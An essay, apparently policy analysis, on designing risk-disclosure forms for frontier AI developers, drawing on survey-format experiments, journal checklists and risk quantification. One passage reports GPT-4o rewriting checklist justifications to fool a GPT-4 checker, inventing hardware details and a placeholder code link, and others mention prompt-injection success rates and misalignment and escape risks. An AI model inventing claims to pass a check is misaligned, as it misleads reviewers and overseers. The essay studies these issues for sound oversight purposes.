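*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports a larger test by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew asked 4,581 US adults about twelve misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure or needing treatment for addiction. Respondents reported each misfortune more often in the yes/no format, by 8 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which 36% reported on the select-all list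 and 52% under yes/no. The ranking of the misfortunes from most to least common hardly changed.

Their evidence on order effects was mixed. On a list of personal traits, people given the select-all version chose whichever trait came first 14 percentage points more often than whichever came last, while the yes/no version showed no such effect. On the two lists of misfortunes, both formats were about equally prone to order effects.

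Neither team knew the true answers. Lau and Kennedy reasoned that people are more likely to hide an addiction or a bankruptcy than to invent one, so the higher figures were probably more accurate. The polling company YouGov checked this directly in 2023 by including water in a list of drinks that people might have tried. When asked yes or no about each drink, 99% said they had tried water, compared with 93% on the select-all list. Among adults under 30, 16% of those given the select-all list left water unticked.

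### How large the difference is

Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, pooled earlier experiments and found that item-by-item yes/no questions produced yes answers at 1.42 times the rate of check-all lists. But the size of the effect varies a great deal. Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, found a much larger gap than Pew did when they asked British adults, some of them face to face, a series of separate yes/no questions. Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no gap when both formats appeared as grids, with every item in one block on the screen.

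| Experiment | Respondents | Subject of the items | Extra yes answers under yes/no (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Students at one US university | Campus life and opinions | About 7 |
| Lau and Kennedy | 4,581 US adults | Misfortunes | 8 |
| Nicolaas and colleagues | Nearly 800 British internet users | Neighbourhoods and ways to reduce poverty | 24 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1,008 members of a web panel | Job hunting, apps, appliances, opinions of surveys | 3 to 15 |
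| Lewis and Sauro, grid | 201 US adults | Websites visited | 0 |
| Lewis and Sauro, separate questions | 260 US adults | Websites visited | 3 (not significant) |

Lewis and Sauro suggest that layout may explain much of the variation, with separate questions producing a larger effect than a grid. They cite the Washington State experiment as evidence, but they understate its effect. It found 0.9 extra ticks per question, and the average comparison had about 12.5 options, so the rise was about 7 percentage points, close to Pew's. Lewis and Sauro reported less than one point because they divided by all 128 options in the three surveys together. A more likely reason for their own null result is that they used lists of only four and six famous websites, which left people little to overlook. The lists on risk forms are usually longer and less familiar.

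In Lewis and Sauro's first survey, 72% of people preferred the select-all list and 13% the yes/no grid. This preference matters for a voluntary scheme that needs companies to come back. Still, the extra clicks are a small part of a company's work on a form. Finding out whether each "no" is true and getting a lawyer to approve it would take more effort, and a regulator wants the company to do that work.

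### When yes is the flattering answer

Pew's case for the yes/no format depends on the items being things people are reluctant to admit. On a risk form, a yes usually claims good practice. A company has more reason to exaggerate its red-teaming than to hide it, so the same 8-point rise could come from exaggeration. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used developers as respondents.

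An earlier Pew test gives some reason to worry about the yes/no format. In 2017, 4,867 adults were asked which of several traits described them well. On the select-all list, 44% chose "honor and duty are my core values", and under yes/no 78% did. Lau and Kennedy say the reason for the gap is unclear, but note that question format tends to affect vague attitudes more than concrete events. Whatever the reason, an item such as "We maintain a strong safety culture" would be a poor choice for a yes/no grid.

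Nicolaas and colleagues also found signs of acquiescence when they followed up their experiment with long interviews of 37 participants. People who had answered the poverty questions without thinking had nearly always said yes, as had most of those who really meant "it depends". One woman found it hard to say no to higher welfare payments, because "what's somebody going to think me saying no". Nicolaas and colleagues had picked most of the 37 because they had answered carelessly before, so the interviews can help explain why people say yes without thinking or without fully agreeing, but not how often they do.

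The people who meant "it depends" are the most relevant to AI companies. Suppose a developer has tested its model for help with biological weapons but not chemical ones, and the form has one row for both. If the only options are "yes" and "no", the policy officer filling it in will very probably pick "yes". A "partly" option, with a line for what is missing, would let the officer answer honestly without embarrassment.

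Some of the additional yes answers would be true, though. In a company of several thousand people, whoever completes the form may not know about a test that another team ran. Having to answer yes or no on every item gives that person a reason to ask, which a select-all list does not. The regulator would then receive some yes answers that came from better searching and some that came from wishful thinking, and could not tell them apart from the form alone.

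Wording can reduce the problem by making the company state any admission explicitly. Each row could replace "yes" and "no" with "We ran this test on the version we released" and "We did not run this test on the version we released". Lau and Kennedy used similar labels ("Yes, has happened to me") because direct wording is known to reduce acquiescence, and Smyth and colleagues recommend putting both possibilities in the question itself. Spelling out both answers is better than reversing the question, because "no" to "Did you release the model without this test?" is easy to misread, and a company could make itself look good by quickly answering "no" to every item. An explicit answer also commits the company to a claim that can be false, which a blank on a select-all list doesn't quite do.

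Companies sometimes choose the unflattering option when a form offers one. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked about task-specific fine-tuning (TSFT), which means training a model to be good at dangerous tasks to see how much harm a determined misuser could do with it. xAI and OpenAI both picked "None – no TSFT safety testing performed". OpenAI explained that, for models whose weights it keeps private, it considers tests on a version without safety training to be enough. Both companies also stated that they had no written policy of notifying outside authorities if a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. In 2026 OpenAI reported that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad deployment inside the company. The companies disclosed all this by choosing from listed options, but they had agreed to answer, and four of the nine companies in the 2026 index had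 not.

### Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form

The OECD's new HAIP form relies much more on closed questions than the first-round form did, as participants had requested. It takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In the form itself, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, 15 of the 31 numbered questions are built around select-all lists, and six more lead to such a list in a follow-up. The second question, on how an organisation finds and evaluates risks, lists 17 practices to tick, from internal red-teaming to assessing what happens when several AI agents interact.

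A list of items makes reports much easier to compare. A reader can count how many developers claim to use independent red teams without searching 24 differently written documents. The list may also remind a company of a practice it would otherwise have forgotten to mention.

The form gives companies few ways to record that they do not do something. None of the 15 questions has a box for "no" or "none of these". A developer that has never hired an independent red team can leave that box blank and tick the others, and its answer will still look full. Among the follow-up lists, only the one on controls for AI agents includes "Not currently implemented", as a single box for the whole list. Fourteen other questions offer a "No", but most are so broad that a large developer would rarely need it. Examples include whether the organisation trains relevant staff in its risk practices and whether it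 supports any digital literacy initiatives.

Eight of the 15 questions offer "Not applicable" as an answer. On the question about security measures during testing, both a developer that tests its models without any such measures and one that does no testing could tick it. Separate boxes for "we do not do this" and "this does not apply to us, because..." would let a regulator distinguish these very different situations.

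In the OECD's list of testing security measures, a blank box may also mean a fourth thing, that the organisation prefers not to go into detail. The instructions allow respondents to complete the list "at the level of detail they consider appropriate", or to describe their approach in general terms under "other". This is a reasonable concession to companies that worry about helping attackers, but it means that nobody can safely infer anything from a blank.

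A tick does not give much information either. The question about finding risks lists practices "both before and after deployment" together, so a tick beside independent red-teaming does not show whether outsiders tested the model before its release. It also does not show which model they tested, how often, or what they found. Some items are hedged, such as using synthetic or anonymised test data "as appropriate". A company that has never used such data can tick that box if it never thought it appropriate.

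Everyone sees the items in the same order, at least in the Word version that organisations can circulate internally. Survey researchers normally shuffle long lists because items near the top are more likely to be chosen. The fixed order is probably a minor fault here, since a team that spends three hours on a form is less likely to stop reading halfway than a student in a hurry.

Version 2.0 still has many open-text questions, and some are more specific than before. One asks who has the authority to approve a deployment, on what evidence and with whose sign-off. The form now asks organisations that say they publish privacy policies for links to them, but does not mark the links as required, so a bare "yes" is still enough. The list of practices for finding risks comes with a separate yes-or-no question on whether a national AI safety institute is involved. This is the only part of the list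 where a developer has to say so if something is absent.

### Picking the highest level

Many of the Future of Life Institute's questions use ordered levels instead of a list of good practices. On safety frameworks, for example, a company picks the highest of four levels that accurately describes it, from having published no framework to having fully implemented one. A question on outside testers has five levels of access, from the interface that ordinary customers use to direct access to the model's internal workings. OpenAI and Meta chose the middle level, a version of the model without safety training or filters. Google DeepMind chose the level below, an ordinary model with its filters switched off.

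Readers can also see from each of these answers what the company is not claiming. A developer that picks the second level has in effect said that no tester got the access described in the third, without having to tick a box marked "no". The levels are specific enough that a tester could dispute the developer's choice.

The wording still lets a company make its external testing look better than it was, because one question is about the highest level of access that any outside evaluator received, and the next is about the longest period that any of them had. A company could give one favoured tester a month with an unfiltered model, give five others two days with the public version, and truthfully report only the month of unfiltered access. Asking for the lowest level as well would take one more click.

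Levels also don't help if a company can avoid choosing one. Anthropic named a tester but left the question about access blank. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported "no changes since last year" at the start of the whistleblowing section, which let them skip the rest of its 16 questions. Of the three companies that continued, only one picked a level for how quickly it promises to handle a report, even though the lowest level was "None".

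The same survey shows how counting ticks on a select-all list can mislead. The institute asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked none and chose "Other", where OpenAI described its procedures and its withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update, and Anthropic gave links. A tally would put Z.ai far ahead on emergency planning. That may be right, but of the three answers, only OpenAI's described a real event. In 2025 Z.ai had ticked every measure except the drill. It may have held one since then, or a different employee may have ticked boxes more readily. Asking for the date of the drill would have helped to show which.

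### Choosing between matched statements

In personality testing, "forced choice" usually means choosing between statements rather than answering yes or no to each one. Job applicants will all say yes if asked whether they are hard-working, so test designers pair statements that sound equally good, such as "I finish what I start" and "I get on well with new people", and make applicants choose the one that is more true. The wish to impress then has little effect on which one they choose.

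Meta-analyses of these tests, including one by Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow in 2019, generally find that applicants inflate their scores less than on ordinary rating scales. Applicants can still fake their answers, especially when the statements are poorly matched. For example, an applicant for a sales job can easily see which of the two above to pick.

Matching statements by how desirable they sound would be much harder for company practices. Test designers can ask many people to rate each statement's desirability and then pair statements with similar ratings. But a developer writes for regulators, investors, customers and possibly a court, who would rate the same statement differently. Its lawyers also have weeks to work out which choice is safer. Many natural pairs are also false choices. A careful company both tests its model before release and monitors it afterwards, so making it pick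 one would hide the other.

Choosing one statement over another also shows only which is truer of the respondent, not how true either is. A company with excellent testing and good monitoring would give the same answer as one with poor testing and no monitoring. Psychologists can partly correct for this with statistical models, but the models need many pairs of statements and many respondents, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

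Matched statements might still work for a few questions about what a company did when two respectable aims conflicted. For example, a regulator could ask what the company did the last time safety tests ran late, and offer the answers "We delayed the launch" and "We launched on time to a restricted group of users". Both are defensible, so the company has less reason to distort its answer, and somebody could check either one. The form would also need a third option for companies whose tests have never run late, and many companies would probably choose it.

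## Does making people complete a checklist improve what they disclose?

Many scientific journals make authors attach a checklist stating which details their paper contains and where. Anyone can read the paper and judge whether the checklist improved it. Outsiders can't make that judgment about a frontier developer's form and the internal records behind it, so the journals provide the best evidence on whether completing a checklist has any effect beyond the checklist itself.

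### The trial at PLOS ONE

The most rigorous test comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what papers on animal experiments should report, including how the animals were housed and whether they were randomly assigned to treatment. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring a completed checklist would improve a journal's papers.

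Researchers randomly assigned 1,689 animal-research manuscripts, submitted to PLOS ONE between March and June 2015, to normal handling or to a checklist group. Authors in the checklist group were told by email that their paper could not advance until they sent in an ARRIVE checklist listing the page where they had addressed each item. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from the normal group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives 762, but the results section and the group sizes show that this is an error.) Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper came from, scored each accepted paper on 38 subitems.

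No paper in either group complied with all 38 subitems. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems under normal handling and 39.5% with the checklist. Only one subitem showed a statistically significant improvement, with the share of papers describing the animals' husbandry, such as their food, lighting and temperature, rising from 52.1% to 74.1%. The checklist also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

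The full results are slightly less bleak than the "one in 38" figure. In the percentages Hair and colleagues list, 29 subitems were higher in the checklist group, six were lower and three were the same. Most of the differences were only a few percentage points, too small for the trial to detect reliably, so a slight general improvement is quite possible. It would still be small for the effort involved. For example, the share of papers explaining how the authors chose the number of animals rose only from 3.5% to 7.5%.

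Hair and colleagues do not explain why husbandry stood out. Perhaps a laboratory already knows its lighting schedule and loses nothing by reporting it, whereas a team that took no precautions against bias has to admit a weakness. This can't be the whole explanation, because fewer than 3% of papers in either group gave details of the animals' housing, which should be about as harmless to disclose.

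The requirement was also weaker than the email implied. If authors ignored it, the journal asked once more and then processed the paper anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers never had a checklist. Excluding them made little difference to the results. More importantly, nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could write "page 7" beside an item that was not on page 7 and the paper would still go forward.

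### The Nature journals' checklist

The Nature journals had much better results. From May 2013 they required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared papers submitted before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. Malcolm Macleod worked on both this study and the PLOS ONE trial. In both, trained assessors scored papers without knowing which group each paper belonged to.

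The group focused on four things a reader needs to know about an animal experiment: whether the researchers assigned animals to treatments at random, whether those measuring the results knew which animals had been treated, how the sample size was chosen, and whether any animals were left out of the analysis. In the Nature journals, 0 of 203 papers covered all four before the change, and 31 of 189 (16%) did afterward. In the other journals, one paper did before the change and one did afterward.

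Authors could satisfy most of these items by stating that they had *not* taken the precaution, and this was how they usually complied. The share of papers reporting a sample-size calculation rose from 2% to 15%. Among papers without one, the share that at least addressed the matter rose from under 2% to 58%. Authors publicly disclosed weaknesses they would once have left out, which is encouraging for anyone designing a risk form, since most of the forms described so far make such omissions easy.

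The checklist probably changed the science much less. Most authors would have finished their main experiments by the time they revised the paper. The share reporting that they had measured results "blind" rose from 4% to 23%, but much of that rise was probably authors reporting a precaution that earlier authors had taken without mentioning it. Some of the new claims may also have been untrue, and the assessors couldn't check them because they had only the papers.

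Two other studies support the finding that reporting improved. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared Nature with Cell in 2013 and 2015 and linked the checklist to better reporting, though not to better reporting of the animals' sex. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* describes software that scores papers automatically. Nature's average score rose by nearly two points in the few years after its editors began pressing authors. PNAS had published several reports calling for more rigour, but its score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

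### Why the two results differ

| | PLOS ONE trial | Nature journals |
|---|---|---|
| When authors completed the checklist | At submission | During revision |
| Length | 20 items with 38 parts | 10 items, some with many parts |
| Editors' involvement | One reminder, then the paper went ahead | Substantial, though nobody measured how strictly editors enforced it |
| Study design | Randomised trial | Before and after, with matched papers elsewhere |

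The gap remains wide even when the PLOS ONE papers are judged on the same four topics instead of the 38 subitems required for full compliance. Hair and colleagues found that five of 340 papers covered all four topics under normal handling, and three of 332 did with the checklist. They may have scored some topics more strictly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Length probably explains some of it. An author with fewer items can spend more time on each, and Hair and colleagues recommend shorter lists. But the two lists are closer in length than they look, because assessors had to break the ARRIVE list into 108 questions and the Nature list into 74 to score papers consistently.

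Timing seems more important. Researchers submitting to PLOS ONE have finished their manuscript and don't know whether the journal will accept it. Researchers revising a paper for a Nature journal are already editing the text, know that the editor is interested, and badly want to satisfy every remaining request.

Hair and colleagues emphasise the editors' role most. They cite an earlier randomised trial by Erik Cobo and colleagues, in which checking manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review improved them. The main weakness of the Nature study is that, as the NPQIP group acknowledge, editors and reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting after May 2013, which might have improved the papers without any checklist. The comparison with matched papers makes a general trend in biology an unlikely cause, but those papers came mostly from journals quite unlike Nature.

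Timing, length and editorial effort all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Editorial effort is the most likely main cause, but even with that effort, five out of six papers in the Nature journals left out at least one of the four topics.

### Checklists that do not match the paper

Checklist answers can be wrong when nobody checks them. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly chosen medical trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. CONSORT is the standard checklist for such trials. Six of the trials needed a special version for their design, but none of them used it. Of the six that used the right checklist, only one had a paper that fully matched its answers on the six items examined.

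Twelve papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but they suggest that some authors misunderstood what an item required. One item begins "If done, who was blinded", which researchers who ran a trial without blinding could take as permission to leave the subject out. Blanco and colleagues recommend deleting "if done". They also suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors, who then read the paper less critically than they should. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023), a review of Danish animal research, found only three checklists among 250 papers from 2018. Some of the answers dismissed matters such as the animals' health as "not relevant".

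### The NeurIPS checklist

Of these, the checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2021 to replace its impact statements is the closest to AI developers' own work. In 2024 it had 15 questions on matters such as limitations, computing resources and safeguards against misuse. Authors answer yes, no or NA and add a short justification. According to the instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review. Reviewers are supposed to consider the answers, and "no" is acceptable with a good reason.

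"NA" is a weak point of the checklist because its meaning changes between questions, so a count of NAs would combine answers with almost nothing in common. The general instructions define it as either "not applicable" or "not available", but on the limitations question it means that the paper has no limitations, and on the ethics question it means that the authors have not read the conference's code of ethics.

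Requiring a justification doesn't guarantee information either. *MaintainCoder* (2025) answers "yes" on ethics with the justification "This paper conforms, in every respect, with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics", which only restates the question. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a far more useful answer on open data, where it says "no" and explains that the public files include the code and cleaned-up records but not the models' raw responses.

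Nobody appears to have compared a large sample of NeurIPS checklist answers with the papers or the work behind them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who invented their results could complete it as easily as anyone else. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS used an earlier checklist in 2019, only 34% of the reviewers who answered a question about it found the authors' answers useful.

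The evidence from language-processing conferences, which introduced a similar checklist in 2020, is more encouraging. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses and found signs that authors had begun to report more about their experiments, including their training settings. Authors claimed to release their code in only 46% of submissions, so many were willing to give the less flattering answer. But this was another before-and-after comparison, and it could not show whether the answers were true.

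### A language model as checker

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant offered to NeurIPS authors to compare their checklist with their paper before they submitted it. Only the authors saw its comments. For each of the 234 submissions it processed, the assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions, which made it hard to tell serious problems from quibbles. About 70% of the 63 authors in the main survey analysis found it useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness.

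The authors' plans suggest they worked more on the checklist than on the paper. Fourteen said they would improve their justifications, while six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing. When authors resubmitted a paper to the assistant, more than half of the justifications they had changed had at least doubled in length. Longer justifications can help readers find information in a paper, but they don't add information the paper lacks.

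Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could cheat the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of computer hardware and a placeholder web address for code, and the assistant accepted both. Today's models are much more capable and would probably detect that the paper never mentioned the hardware. But if the same false claim appeared in both the paper and the checklist, comparing the two would not expose it.

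Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a conference that has since gone further by testing authors' answers against their code. For 36 accepted papers, authors filled in a row for every table and figure of results, giving the command that should reproduce it, the expected output, and whether their files could reproduce all, part or none of it. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues in ten papers, such as missing code and results that did not match. They would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue. They eventually closed all 20, though they could not fully reproduce every result.

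Each of the 20 issues referred to something the author had stated in the checklist. The answers also made the agent less demanding. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers with blank checklists, the agent flagged 72% of the results for authors to act on, compared with 58% when it could read their answers. Authors' explanations may have prevented pointless requests, for instance by pointing out that private data made a full test impossible, but they may also have led the agent to drop some justified ones. The experiment had no independent assessment of each result, so it can't show which happened more often.

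### Prompt or receipt

Completing a checklist can make someone look up a fact or correct the document, or it can show only that they completed it. The same list can do both, as the ARRIVE checklist did when it improved the reporting of husbandry and little else. What happens after the author submits the checklist seems to matter more than its wording. At the Nature journals and the 2026 conference, someone could send the work back while the authors could still change it and risked losing a publication.

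Most frontier AI reporting is closer to the PLOS ONE arrangement than to that of the Nature journals. The OECD did not check the substance of the first HAIP reports, so companies risked nothing if their answers did not match their documents. The EU's AI Office is better placed to follow the Nature journals' example, because it receives a long model report around the time of release and could return a report that lacked what the company said was in it.

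Even then, companies will probably be less forthcoming than scientists, because a developer that admits to a missing safeguard may face a lawsuit, while a biologist who admits to skipping a sample-size calculation risks some embarrassment. A regulator could make the admission easier by treating it as a complete answer, as the assessors of the Nature papers did. An item might read, "State in the model report that outside testers used a version without safety filters, or that none did, and give the section here." Nobody has tried this with an AI developer, but an official could check ten such answers against the model report in an afternoon and return any that did not match before accepting the report.

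## When is it useful to ask developers for numbers?

Risk forms often ask for a mix of three different kinds of number. A measurement records something that has already happened, such as the share of red-team attacks that got past a model's safeguards. A rating places a judgement on a scale, such as a likelihood of 3 out of 5. A probability of future harm is a forecast, such as a 1% chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack within a year. Outsiders can repeat a measurement and can eventually compare some forecasts with events, but nobody can show that a rating of 3 out of 5 is wrong unless the form defines what a 3 means.

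### Measured results

A number can add a lot to a vague sentence. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, a public test in which people ask an AI agent to do harmful things. The table beside this gives a violation rate of 0.30, so "most" meant about seven in ten. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, 33% of attacks succeeded, a result that a company could easily leave out when describing its defences in a text box.

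A success rate means little unless you know how hard the attackers tried. A 1% success rate for attacks copied from an old paper may be more worrying than a 20% rate for a skilled team given a month. The number of attempts matters too. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be 6%, because a model with that rate would resist all 50 about one time in twenty. A form should therefore ask how many attempts were made, how many succeeded, who made the attempts, and which version of the model they attacked.

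Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives much of this detail for a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold improvement, below its 2.8-fold threshold for stronger safeguards. If we treat the 25% as exact, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, well within the range of 50% to 76%. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A form with one box for "2.53" would have hidden this uncertainty. It might also have hidden that participants used Claude Opus 4, an older model than the Opus 4.6 that the report mainly covered.

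Counts are also useful for reporting failures. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run contractors' conversations with its models without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted eleven months and involved 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could have accurately described this as "a gap in filter coverage for some users", but the count shows how large the gap was and lets a regulator ask how many of the exchanges were about biology.

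### What "low" means

Anthropic expresses its overall conclusions in words. In February it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from these words whether the risk doubled, grew a hundredfold or barely grew. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's individual arguments still pointed to "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. A number with a range would have shown the best estimate and the uncertainty separately.

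People also interpret such words very differently. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant by words such as "unlikely". US intelligence agencies give each term an official range, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets after each word raised the overlap to 66%, while a pop-up note or a link to a table helped much less. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by David Budescu and colleagues in which participants opened a linked table only one time in eight.

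Professionals also disagree. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) found that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One thought "triggering is likely" meant avalanches on 8 slopes out of 100. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is alarming to someone standing on the slope. Similarly, an engineer might call a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe "low" because the catastrophe probably won't happen, while a nuclear regulator would consider the same chance intolerable.

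Even official scales define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–100% to the UN's climate panel, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. A form that uses such words should print its own range beside every option, not in an appendix. The experiments tested how people interpret others' judgements, but employees filling in a form also have to interpret its options, so two developers who tick "unlikely" may have very different probabilities in mind.

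### Risk matrices and rounding

Many forms ask for a likelihood rating and a severity rating, then combine them by multiplication or with a coloured grid called a risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these grids can give very different risks the same rating and can even rank a small risk above a large one.

Suppose a likelihood of 1–10% scores 2 and one of 10–50% scores 3, while 10–100 deaths score 3 and 100–1,000 deaths score 4. A hazard with a 9% chance of killing 900 people gets 2 × 4 = 8. Another with a 12% chance of killing 20 people gets 3 × 3 = 9, so it takes priority even though its expected death toll is 2.4 and the first hazard's is 81. If a severity score of 5 means "more than 1,000 deaths", a bad industrial accident and a global pandemic also get the same severity score. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse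 than chance when the severe hazards are also the rare ones, as is usual with frontier AI.

Multiplying verbal ratings is no better. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes a formula from Anthropic's August report that multiplies, for each type of misalignment, the probability that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic rates most of these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", and leaves one unrated. If "low" could mean anything from 1% to 20%, the product of a low probability and a low unprevented share could be anything from 0.01% to 4%. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if somebody can measure the factors. Critics can at least use the formula to see where to direct their objections.

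Coarse ratings often hide real distinctions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to match common verbal categories, including those of the US intelligence agencies. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision had contained real information. But these forecasters were answering questions whose outcomes later became known, and they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody knows whether a developer who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 2% instead of 1% is drawing a real distinction.

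A form can also collect more than one rating per risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, had participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A developer answering this way would have to give a probability for catastrophic harm, and even a zero would be a definite claim. But if the form accepted only whole points, the developer couldn't enter a probability between 0% and 1%, the range that most of the argument about catastrophic risk is about.

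Every score needs a stated reason, whatever the scale. Many data protection impact assessments give scores without reasons. Canada's algorithmic assessment avoids this problem by awarding fixed points for factual answers.

### Probabilities of disaster

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a disaster vary so widely that they provide little guidance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

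Some of these people are estimating different things. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. These are very different claims, because many catastrophes would leave most people alive. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, a month after the company rated the misalignment risk from its models "low". These judgements are compatible because Hubinger was talking about all AI over a decade, and the company about the models it already had. A developer asked only for "the probability of catastrophe" could give either answer.

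In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to putting any number on the risk of extinction from AI. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton agrees that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". This is a good reason to keep a bare probability of extinction off a form, but a weaker reason to leave out questions about narrower harms, where a developer can show how it reached its number.

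The developer could first give a range and its best guess within it. "Between 0.1% and 5%, most likely 1%" conveys much more doubt than "1%". It should also name a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to provide a starting point. For example, a company estimating the chance that outsiders will find a general way around its safeguards within a month of launch could start with how often that happened to its last ten models. Finally, the developer should state the assumptions that most affect its estimate, such as whether thieves could copy the model.

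Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine all three in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, which graded companies' safety frameworks. They divide a risk into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack, and first estimate the harm without AI. Experts then estimate how much a model with given test scores would change each part of the calculation, giving a most likely value and a range for each. A computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a range for the total.

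An invented cybercrime example shows the arithmetic without the ranges. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million:

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100 million a year

With an AI model's help, the groups attempt eight attacks each and 3% succeed:

100 × 8 × 0.03 × $10 million = $240 million a year

The model's contribution is $140 million a year. A critic who doubts the 3% can replace it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with "AI may significantly increase cyber risk". Murray and colleagues also point out that a word like "significantly" is harder to prove wrong than a predicted tenfold rise in damage, which would embarrass the people who predicted it if losses stayed flat.

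However, a number produced by multiplying guesses is still a guess. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on harm from AI to test their models against, and they have experimented with using language models as estimators because so few people know both AI and the relevant risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that SaferAI has applied the approach to nine cybersecurity risks, but describes frontier AI risk modelling as being at an early stage and the limits of expert estimates as underexplored. Cybercrime is probably the easiest place to start, because it happens every day and its damage can be measured in dollars. Almost every factor in a model of an AI system escaping its developer's control would be a guess.

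### Scoring forecasts

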